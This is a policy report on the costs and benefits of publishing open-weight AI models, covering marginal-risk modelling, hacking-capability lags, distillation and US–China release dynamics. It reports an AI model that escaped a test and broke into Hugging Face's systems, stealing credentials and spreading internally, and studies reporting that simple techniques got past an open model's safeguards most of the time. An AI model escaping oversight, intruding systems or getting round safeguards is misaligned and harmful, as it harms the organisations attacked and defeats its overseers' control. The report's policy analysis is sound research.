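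The study shows that open weights make more kinds of research possible, but it does not estimate the value of that research. The benefits went largely to countries that already lead in AI. Authors at American organisations contributed to 64 per cent of the papers and authors at Chinese ones to 38 per cent, with some papers involving both. Since about 63 per cent of the papers needed the weights of an American model, Chinese researchers very probably gained from American releases.

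Scientists elsewhere also use open models. Dunivin's adjusted figures imply that, among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family and had no visible link to China, about 28 per cent used an open model. Many of those authors may only have prompted the model, in which case they could have done the same work with a closed one.

### Privacy and independence

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to a company abroad. If the law forbids sending them, a local model may be the only kind it can use. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from a Brussels think tank, singles out health care, public administration and cybersecurity as areas where local control matters most. Nagle told Eastwood that many companies wrongly believe an open model would make their data public. Organisations that use an open model through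 a hosting company do not get the benefit of local control, because they still have to trust the host with their data.

Local copies also protect users from being cut off, as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026 when the American export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo based on a workshop held five days after the order, describes the main reaction abroad as alarm that Washington had a "kill switch", with much less concern about what the models could do.

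A downloaded model has value as insurance, even if nobody ever needs it. Suppose a bank would lose $10 million if its AI provider cut it off, and puts the chance of that at 2 per cent a year (invented figures). A downloaded model that could fully replace the provider's would be worth up to $200,000 a year to the bank. In practice it would be worth less, because the bank would probably still depend on foreign chips, and the open model might not do everything the closed one did. The Stanford FSI memo predicts that countries will want guaranteed access to the best closed models for some purposes, even if open ones are good enough for most.

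### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of an open model helping a foreign defender involves both privacy and independence. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, according to The Stack. The agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, collected login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

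Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what an intruder had done. The team first tried leading models through commercial services. The records contained real attack commands, and the services' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The team finished the work by running Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

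A Chinese release therefore helped an American company, and probably many people elsewhere who rely on its website. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the intruder, the OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, was running with reduced safeguards.

The case does not show how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours when it would usually take days, but that compares work done with AI and work done without it, rather than GLM-5.2 with another model. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and Commey lists other things nobody measured, such as how often hosted models refuse this kind of work and how long it takes to get an exception. Hugging Face did not name the services, so outsiders can't check its account with them. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the lesson. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI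 model*, notes that its business depends on open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the incident showed there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would perform. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines.

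That model need not be public. Commey suggests that a provider could lift its blocks for responders whose identity it has checked, or that an operator of critical infrastructure could keep a private model for emergencies. Either arrangement could work well for a large American company. A small firm in Dhaka is much less likely to be on a provider's list of trusted responders, so defenders like it may gain the most from public weights. Attackers also benefit, because no provider controls who uses public weights. The thief who broke into South Korean financial institutions that autumn used GLM-5.3, the next version of the model that had helped Hugging Face.

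### What comes back to the releasing country

Some of the benefit abroad returns to the publisher or its government, and that part is not an externality if they took it into account. Suppose a clinic in Dhaka gains $100 from a version of Qwen and pays Alibaba's cloud service $10 to run it, leaving the clinic $90 better off (all figures are invented). If $4 of Alibaba's $10 is profit, it has a commercial reason to consider that $4 when deciding whether to publish, but not the clinic's $90.

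Cloud sales are the most direct return to a model's publisher. Stanford HAI suggests that Singapore's decision to build a national model on Qwen may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. A publisher can also benefit when its product becomes a standard. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) gives the example of TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI, which works easily with the special processors in Google's cloud. The Chinese government gains diplomatically by presenting shared models as help for African development.

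Foreign developers also improve open-weight models for free. Hugging Face used a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. The compression made the model cheaper to run, apparently at no cost to its developer, Z.ai.

These returns can easily be zero. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid Chinese developers nothing, and Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether giving models away will prove lucrative. Where returns are small, most of the benefit abroad is external, and a publisher that considers only its own profit will release too little. Commey points out that a company may also publish too readily if doing so establishes a standard or weakens a competitor while others bear the harm from misuse.

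### Where the money moved

When a free model hurts a competitor, the competitor's share price may show it. Taboga compared how markets moved around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
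| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad American market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors apparently concluded that the world would need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim for Kimi K3, which it priced only somewhat below the best closed models. Taboga thinks investors saw Moonshot as one more supplier of an existing product, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and had little else to sell. Alibaba also develops models, but it has shops, a cloud business and millions of customers.

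On this evidence, R1 mainly hurt shareholders of American companies, while the heaviest losses after Kimi K3 were domestic, falling on other Chinese developers. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these movements. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip makers and fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The effect of open weights is also hard to isolate because Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3's weights until 27 July, ten days after the period ended, so investors were reacting to a new hosted service and a promise to publish the weights.

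The fall in Nvidia's value also reflected investors' forecasts, which proved wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter also rose nearly fortyfold in the 18 months after R1, although these models' share of traffic there fell from 64 to 23 per cent. Taboga concludes that open models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them, much as free software did in the 1990s, when companies learned to make money from support and services.

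Share prices don't measure how much customers gained. Some of what Z.ai's shareholders lost may have gone to users through lower prices, and some to Moonshot as customers switched. A shift of business from one Chinese developer to another does little to help a clinic abroad.

### Whether poorer countries gain

Running a published model well still takes powerful hardware and skilled staff. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised processors, and even Moonshot ran short of capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch. CFG reports that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, and that only 17 per cent of its small and medium-sized firms use AI. Most poorer countries probably face a worse shortage of skilled staff.

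Small models and cheap hosting weaken this objection. Du estimates that processing a 100-page document costs about $0.003 at $0.10 per million tokens, which almost any organisation can afford. But that price was for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is closed. A user who needs only a cheap service may not need open weights, but one who needs a Khmer model or has to keep records on site probably does.

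A free foreign model may also discourage local developers. A start-up in Nairobi that wants to train its own Swahili model will struggle to raise money if investors can point to Qwen. CFG warns that Europe would exchange one dependence for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically, and proposes using public procurement to support European developers. Mistral is an example of why they need support. Its models lag the best American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months, cost more per token, and have lost most of the developers who used to build on them. Those developers may have left because of competition from free models, or simply because Mistral's models are weaker.

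Local developers can gain from foreign weights too. AI Singapore could offer better models sooner by switching to them. It may have lost some experience in building models from scratch, but it kept its language data and its skill in adapting models, which it can apply to later base models. A country that could never have afforded to train a large model had little local development for foreign weights to discourage.

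There seems to be no systematic survey of what people in low-income countries think they have gained from open-weight models. Stanford HAI expects organisations in poorer countries to value Chinese models that are affordable and good enough, which is a reasonable prediction but not a report from users. Advocates often cite figures about other subjects. For instance, a European Commission study estimated that open-source software brought the European economy €65–95 billion from about €1 billion of investment in 2018. But ordinary software needs far less hardware than a large model, and Europe is not a low-income region.

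A survey would also have to include people who are affected by the model but did not choose to use it. The Stanford FSI memo lists the loss of informal jobs and falling pay for outsourced work among the AI risks that poorer countries take most seriously. If a call centre in Manila replaces half its staff with a free model, its owners will report a gain, but the workers who lost their jobs will report a loss.

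## What one release adds when other models are available

The marginal effect of a release is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The thief who broke into South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The thief could perhaps have managed with the other two if DeepSeek had never published V4.1-Flash, so its release may have had almost no marginal effect on these thefts. The same reasoning applies to benefits. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on models from several developers, so it could probably have done without any one of them.

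Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea into the debate over open weights with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which focuses on marginal risk, the harmful side of the marginal effect. Someone who wants to show that open models make phishing worse, for example, should first describe how much phishing there would be without them and how well existing defences, such as email filters, would cope. Only then can they show how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most existing research was too limited to support such a comparison.

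How much a release adds depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI expected gpt-oss to add only a little biological capability, because another open model already scored about as well. The same release would have added much more if there had been no other open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* warns that assessors need a shared baseline and often struggle to establish one.

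### Who gains from a release

Commey expresses the comparison in equations. In this setup, a company has built a model useful for both attack and defence, and three groups want it. If the company withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute. Defenders, such as the many small teams that maintain software, can look for one too, but they often have fewer ways to get it. Opportunistic adversaries depend on cheap public access.

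A group may get a substitute by developing one, stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for another developer to publish one. Commey gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates to get a total, λ, written λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. If the total rate stays constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt).

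Publishing the model gives every group the capability at once. A group is better off at time t because of the release only if it would otherwise still lack a substitute, so its expected gain is q·exp(−λt), where q measures how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrations, not estimates, and sets q at 1 for every group.

| Group | Yearly rate of finding a substitute | Average wait | Gain from release, at one year |
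|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | 0 | No substitute | 1.00 |

Withholding the model would therefore hold back petty criminals most, and it would hold back defenders more than the state agencies it might be aimed at.

The defenders' advantage depends heavily on the values assumed. Commey's own baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to sophisticated adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). The gains at one year then become 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, and over any period shorter than about seven months, adversaries gain more. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes quickly (λD = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λS = 0.2). In that case, a release adds 0.82 to the adversaries after a year and 0.22 to the defenders.

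The gains also don't show whether the company should publish, because a unit of capability may do more harm in one group's hands than good in another's. In the table, the two kinds of adversary gain 1.39 in total and defenders gain 0.50. For the release to do as much good as harm, a unit would have to do about 2.8 times as much good with defenders as it does harm with adversaries. This assumes that a unit does the same harm with either kind of adversary, and it ignores any lasting loss from being unable to recall the weights.

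### When publishing becomes better than withholding

The faster sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes, the less a company achieves by withholding its model. In a simplified version of the calculation, Commey shows that there can be a threshold rate, λS\*, below which controlled access is better for society and above which publication is better:

λS\* = ρθ / (1 − θ), where θ = −ρΨ(0) / (αqS).

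Here ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year. Ψ(0) is the value of publishing minus the value of withholding if sophisticated adversaries would never find a substitute. The product αqS is the harm they do each year once they have the capability. So θ is the net loss from publishing in that case, as a share of all the harm those adversaries would do if they had the model from the start.

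If θ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.525, which means publication is better if sophisticated adversaries would take less than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the average would have to be less than about nine months.

How quickly states find substitutes may not affect which option is better. If a release would enable enough petty crime, the threshold θ is 1 or more and controlled access is always better. If the other benefits of openness are large enough, θ is zero or less and publication is always better. Saying that "our adversaries have it already" therefore can't justify a release without some estimate of what everyone else would do with it.

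### Four policies compared

Commey's fuller calculation compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. With the baseline inputs, a head start of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation.

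To test how much the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey varied 13 of them together and calculated the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen to illustrate the arguments, and nobody knows whether real conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere in those ranges. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 per cent. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent.

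On these assumptions, whether controlled access is the best option depends more on how many petty criminals a release would enable than on how quickly a foreign state could find another model. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of combinations at the lowest level of opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent at the highest. It is best in 25.3 per cent of combinations where sophisticated adversaries are slowest to find substitutes relative to defenders, and in 12.9 per cent where they are fastest.

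Safeguarded release does well partly because Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's model between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some casual attackers give up after one refusal. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model. Still, safeguards that weak probably deter much less than 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse.

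Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for letting defenders go first in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch, so the attacker still has less to do if both get a better model on the same day. Giving it to the defender first leaves the attacker with the previous generation of AI for a while. But they assume that the attacker stays a generation behind until the company publishes the model, whereas Commey allows for the attacker finding a substitute before then.

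Anthropic tried something like this policy in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, before GLM-5.3 made similar hacking skills available to everyone about five months later. Commey's formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute, and before the head start ends, is

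μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95), a five-month head start succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited one would succeed only 72 per cent of the time. And an American company that plans a head start of a year can't count on getting it, because a Chinese company may end it with a release of its own.

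### When another country also publishes

Commey's equations do not include countries, although Commey notes that DeepSeek's R1 shortened any advantage the United States could gain by withholding models on its own. The following extension is this report's illustration and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the US government is deciding whether to allow a release, and Chinese releases contribute 0.65 to the sophisticated adversaries' rate of 0.95. Theft, distillation and the adversaries' own research contribute the other 0.30. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing, the American release adds exp(−0.95), or 0.39, after a year. If they stopped, it would add exp(−0.30), or 0.74. A decision in Beijing could therefore nearly double the marginal effect of the same American release.

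Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so the other groups' rates should also include the 0.65. If the defenders' total is still 0.70, only 0.05 of it would then come from other routes. Opportunistic adversaries would have a rate of zero from other routes.

| Group | Gain from the American release if China publishes | Gain if China stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39 | 0.74 |
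| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | 0.52 | 1.00 |

An opportunistic adversary gains less from the American release when China also publishes open-weight models, because a Chinese model may soon do just as well. If China stops publishing them, the American release becomes both more dangerous and more useful. Defenders would lose more from a Chinese ban than sophisticated adversaries would, because those adversaries can steal models instead.

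The numbers also show why one country's restraint may seem pointless. If only the United States withholds its model, a sophisticated adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having an equivalent after a year. If China withholds its model too, the chance is 26 per cent. The table holds Chinese policy fixed, so it does not account for whether American restraint would persuade China to follow.

The illustration assumes that everyone can run the foreign model. A state agency or a large company with enough hardware can use Kimi K3 as a substitute, but a petty criminal or a clinic can't unless a hosting company offers it to them. Releasing a small American model could therefore have a large marginal effect even in a month when a Chinese company releases a much stronger one.

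### How quickly open models catch up

Real substitution rates are unknown, but several groups have measured the frontier lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. In 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few simulated networks, but a criminal who wants to attack a company without help needs a model that can carry out these longer attacks. UK AISI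 also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 has since matched them at least in part. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored the same on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag was broadly unchanged.

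| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | UK AISI, short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months | UK AISI, simulated network |
| GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | Best closed models | 6–7 months | Barry, index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months | UK AISI, three harder networks |

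Estimates of the lag for AI in general are similar or a little longer. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in February 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla.

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable, because closed models have been improving so fast. On the browser-attack test where Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, the leading American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An adversary who needed a complete, working attack would not have found Kimi K3 an adequate substitute. The closed models have since improved again. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's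 hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

### From a lag to a marginal effect

The lag differs from an adversary's waiting time. A state may steal a model the day a company finishes it, and a small hospital may need a year to start using a published one. Commey therefore leaves λS and λD open.

The lag is still a useful guide to the effect of publishing the weights of one of the best closed models. If an open model would match it in four to seven months anyway, the release would bring the capability forward by that much for people who had no other route to it and could run either model. A constant rate describes this badly, because at Commey's baseline 39 per cent of sophisticated adversaries would still lack a substitute after a year, whereas with a fixed lag of six months they would all gain one at six months.

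Most open releases are not that close to the frontier, so the better comparison is with the next open model. In UK AISI's and CAISI's tests, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Kimi K3 in late July, GLM-5.3 by mid-September and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Each held the lead for roughly two months. If any one of them had not been released, attackers and defenders would probably have waited about two months for something as good. But all four came from two Chinese companies, so if China had banned publication in June, the wait would have been much longer.

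What a release adds also depends on the task. By Constantin's figures, K3.1 Pro added nothing to what attackers could already download, as measured by Moonshot's in-house test. But UK AISI calls it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, so the release did add something for long attacks. Moonshot also reduced the model's hacking skills, which shows that q, in Commey's terms, is partly the developer's choice. A government that can't control λ could still ask developers to lower q.

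### Price and availability

A release can have a marginal effect without making anything new possible, if it makes an existing capability much cheaper. UK AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair could complete every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

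These pairs are a fairer comparison than the costs of the long network attacks, where V4-Pro achieved less for the money. An attacker with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with V4-Pro. The figures use developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

Neither price matters to a state agency, but for an opportunistic adversary the price may determine whether a crime is profitable. Commey's calculation treats a substitute as something a group either has or lacks, so it omits much of this effect. A low price also helps defenders, since a volunteer who maintains free software can afford to check far more code at 28 cents a task.

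Part of V4-Pro's low price doesn't depend on open weights, since DeepSeek could have sold cheap access and kept the weights private. Publishing them lets other hosts compete and prevents DeepSeek from later raising the price for everyone, but UK AISI's figures don't separate these effects from DeepSeek's own pricing.

### Copying from closed models

Keeping a model's weights secret may not fully withhold the model, because developers can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say Chinese developers distilled closed American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If so, developers are using closed models to build open substitutes for them.

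A state, or a company with thousands of accounts and a data centre, can take this route, but a petty criminal hardly can. Once the company publishes the result, petty criminals can use it too. An American developer that improves its hosted model may therefore shorten the wait for everyone. In the two-country illustration, some of the 0.65 credited to Chinese releases would depend on how well American companies police their own services.

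How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models is uncertain. The committees are political bodies with a case to make against China, and the lag is weak evidence of distillation. A developer that copied the American models would stay some months behind them, but so would one that did its own research with fewer chips.

GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer may not need to copy a particular model to match its skills. Mythos Preview was available only to selected defenders, which should have made it hard to distil on a large scale, yet Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking skills, about five months later. Z.ai may have learned from other closed models instead. Kimi K3's low scores on browser attacks might be evidence against this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Closed models often refuse to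 write attacks, so a developer who relied on their answers would have few attacks to copy.

Theft would be a more complete substitute for a release, because a thief gets the whole model. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody had publicly confirmed a case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers. A state that stole a model would have no reason to announce it.

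### What happened after GLM-5.3

In April 2026, some commentators predicted a disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. The release of GLM-5.3 provides a rough test of that prediction. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little evidence that much had changed. On this view, publication in April would have sped up a rise in attacks that was coming anyway.

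Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people began calling the month Black October. Lambert, a researcher who generally defends open models, was nervous about the argument but largely stood by it. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

Neither the quiet September nor the busy October shows the marginal effect of GLM-5.3. Many of the disclosures came from defenders, who publish a flaw so that people will fix it. Closed models were also finding flaws, and attackers may take months to turn a flaw into a theft. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. To isolate the effect of the release, investigators would need to know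 which model each attacker used and what the attacker would have done without it.

### Whether small effects add up

Bengio and colleagues raise the main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk. Each release may add an acceptable amount of risk, but many releases together can add a large amount. Suppose a government allows any release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than 5 per cent over the best open model already available. After 15 releases at the limit, the success rate would have doubled without any company breaking the rule.

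Open models improved in a similar way in 2026. In July, Kimi K3 got further through UK AISI's simulated company network than GLM-5.2, the best open model of June. By November, K3.1 Pro was performing as well on harder networks as Mythos 5, which had been the best closed model in June. Each open model was a moderate improvement on its predecessor, but just five months earlier open models had been stalling a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network.

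Looking only at the small increase in capability that each release gives attackers can be misleading, and how misleading depends on the baseline. If assessors compare each release with the best open model available that day, the increases add up exactly to the total, and anyone who keeps a running count can see it. The problem is worse if they compare each release with what other companies would soon have published anyway. Suppose two companies publish equally good models in the same week. If either had held back, attackers would have used the other's model, so each release has a marginal effect of zero. If both had held back, attackers would have had neither model. The two releases together therefore help attackers, and dividing responsibility for that between the companies or their countries requires a different method.

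Moonshot and Z.ai could each be right that someone else will publish a similar model anyway, even if nobody would do so if both companies held back. This is a reasonable defence for a single company that has no influence over the others, but a much weaker one for a government that could stop all of them at once.

Harm may also grow faster than capability. Commey's full calculation assumes that each further unit of advantage for attackers over defenders does more damage than the last. In that calculation, harm rises by 0.32 as attackers go from one unit behind defenders to level with them, by 0.68 as they go from level to one unit ahead, and by 0.91 as they go from one unit ahead to two. A release that would be harmless when attackers are well behind could therefore do serious damage when they are ahead, even if it adds the same amount of capability.

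The objection assumes, however, that defenders do not keep up. Benefits also add up over a series of releases, so a small software team that checks its code with each new open model may be safer after ten releases than after one. On Commey's curve, attackers' advantage does not grow if attackers and defenders improve equally. In Landolt and colleagues' game, however, a defender can end up worse off even when both sides get the same better model. Which result holds depends on how quickly people install patches, which probably varies a great deal between a large bank and a town council.

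Open releases account for only part of the increase in risk. Closed models improved over the same months, and a state that can steal, distil or misuse them would have become more dangerous even if nobody had published any weights. The accumulated effect of open releases is probably clearest for opportunistic adversaries. Fasano and colleagues tried the techniques that had worked on GLM-5.3 against Anthropic's safeguarded models, and none succeeded, though Anthropic was testing its own models.

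A government could answer the objection by assessing a whole policy instead of one model at a time. It would compare a year when its companies publish everything they plan to with one when they publish nothing. For China in 2026, this means estimating how good the best non-Chinese open model would have been at hacking, and how much sooner or later other developers would have released their models. UK AISI's comparison in July covered only GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, so it can't provide that baseline.

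## How one country's releases change other countries' choices

If the Chinese government had stopped companies from publishing models in 2026, American companies might have published more to win users left without new Chinese models, or less because they no longer had to compete with free Chinese ones. How much difference China's policy made that year depends partly on which would have happened. Companies and governments have often acted soon after a foreign release, but that doesn't show they acted because of it. The best evidence that they did is the reasons the decision-makers gave, though even those can be self-serving.

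### Replies and coincidences

Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on 24 February 2023. The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, published ChatGLM-6B 18 days later, almost certainly too soon to have trained it in response. Zhipu and Tsinghua University had already released the weights of a larger model, GLM-130B, in August 2022. But Llama did influence how Chinese companies built their models. Alibaba's engineers wrote in 2023 that they had adopted Llama's approach for the first Qwen models, and the Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B. Using Llama's design saved these companies work but did not oblige them to release the resulting models.

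Chinese developers gave other reasons for publishing that don't depend on what Meta does. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that publishing earns it respect. Luong also describes an industrial motive. Cheap open models help Chinese factories and laboratories use AI, and the data from that use may improve later models in ways that American companies can't easily copy.

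DeepSeek's R1, published on 20 January 2025, provoked clearer responses. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, then published the weights of some of its main ones. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness helps adoption. Alibaba is a weaker example of a response to R1, because Qwen was in development long before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

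In the United States, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit 11 days after R1's release that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, though changing course was not its top priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Altman told CNBC that month that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this had "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor. His statement is the best evidence that one country's releases caused a major release in another, although he had an interest in presenting a product launch as a national service.

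Competition from Chinese open-weight models does not always lead American companies to release their own. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the world would settle on one open standard and that it should be American. The next year Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, although Chinese competition had grown.

Politicians in Washington at first wanted to restrict China more than to compete with it in openness. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party responded to R1 by calling for tighter export controls and for plans in case those controls failed, according to CyberScoop. That July the American and Chinese governments published AI action plans that both called for open models. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes this as a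 shift for the United States. The plans came out three days apart, so neither can have been a reply to the other.

Several events in July 2026 are just as easy to misread. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a ranking for building web pages, replacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). On 24 July a group of American technology companies issued Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter in favour of open weights. More than 200 organisations eventually signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Anthropic.

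*America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reads the letter as rejecting a ban on open weights and denying that Moonshot built Kimi from stolen material. But the letter names neither Kimi nor China. It argues that open weights widen access, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and it asks policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions". It does defend distillation as a common technique, but accepts that unlawful copying is a problem.

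The threat of US action against Chinese AI explains the letter at least as well as the release of a Chinese model does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could sanction foreign models that stole American intellectual property, and had suggested putting pressure on companies that use Chinese AI, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. DoorDash, which runs 25 families of Chinese models, signed the letter, as did Coinbase, which had moved staff to Kimi and GLM. Such companies have good reason to oppose restrictions on open weights, whichever country the weights come from.

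The bill that advanced in Congress that September was explicitly a response to competition with China, according to a press release from its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Evans introduced it on 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026), and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. The bill would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to the use of American open models, assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, and publish comparisons of the two. The summary mentions no money for training models, which American open developers say they lack.

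The House committees' report of November 2026 is the clearest case of a government body responding to foreign releases. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. Their first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says the committees examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

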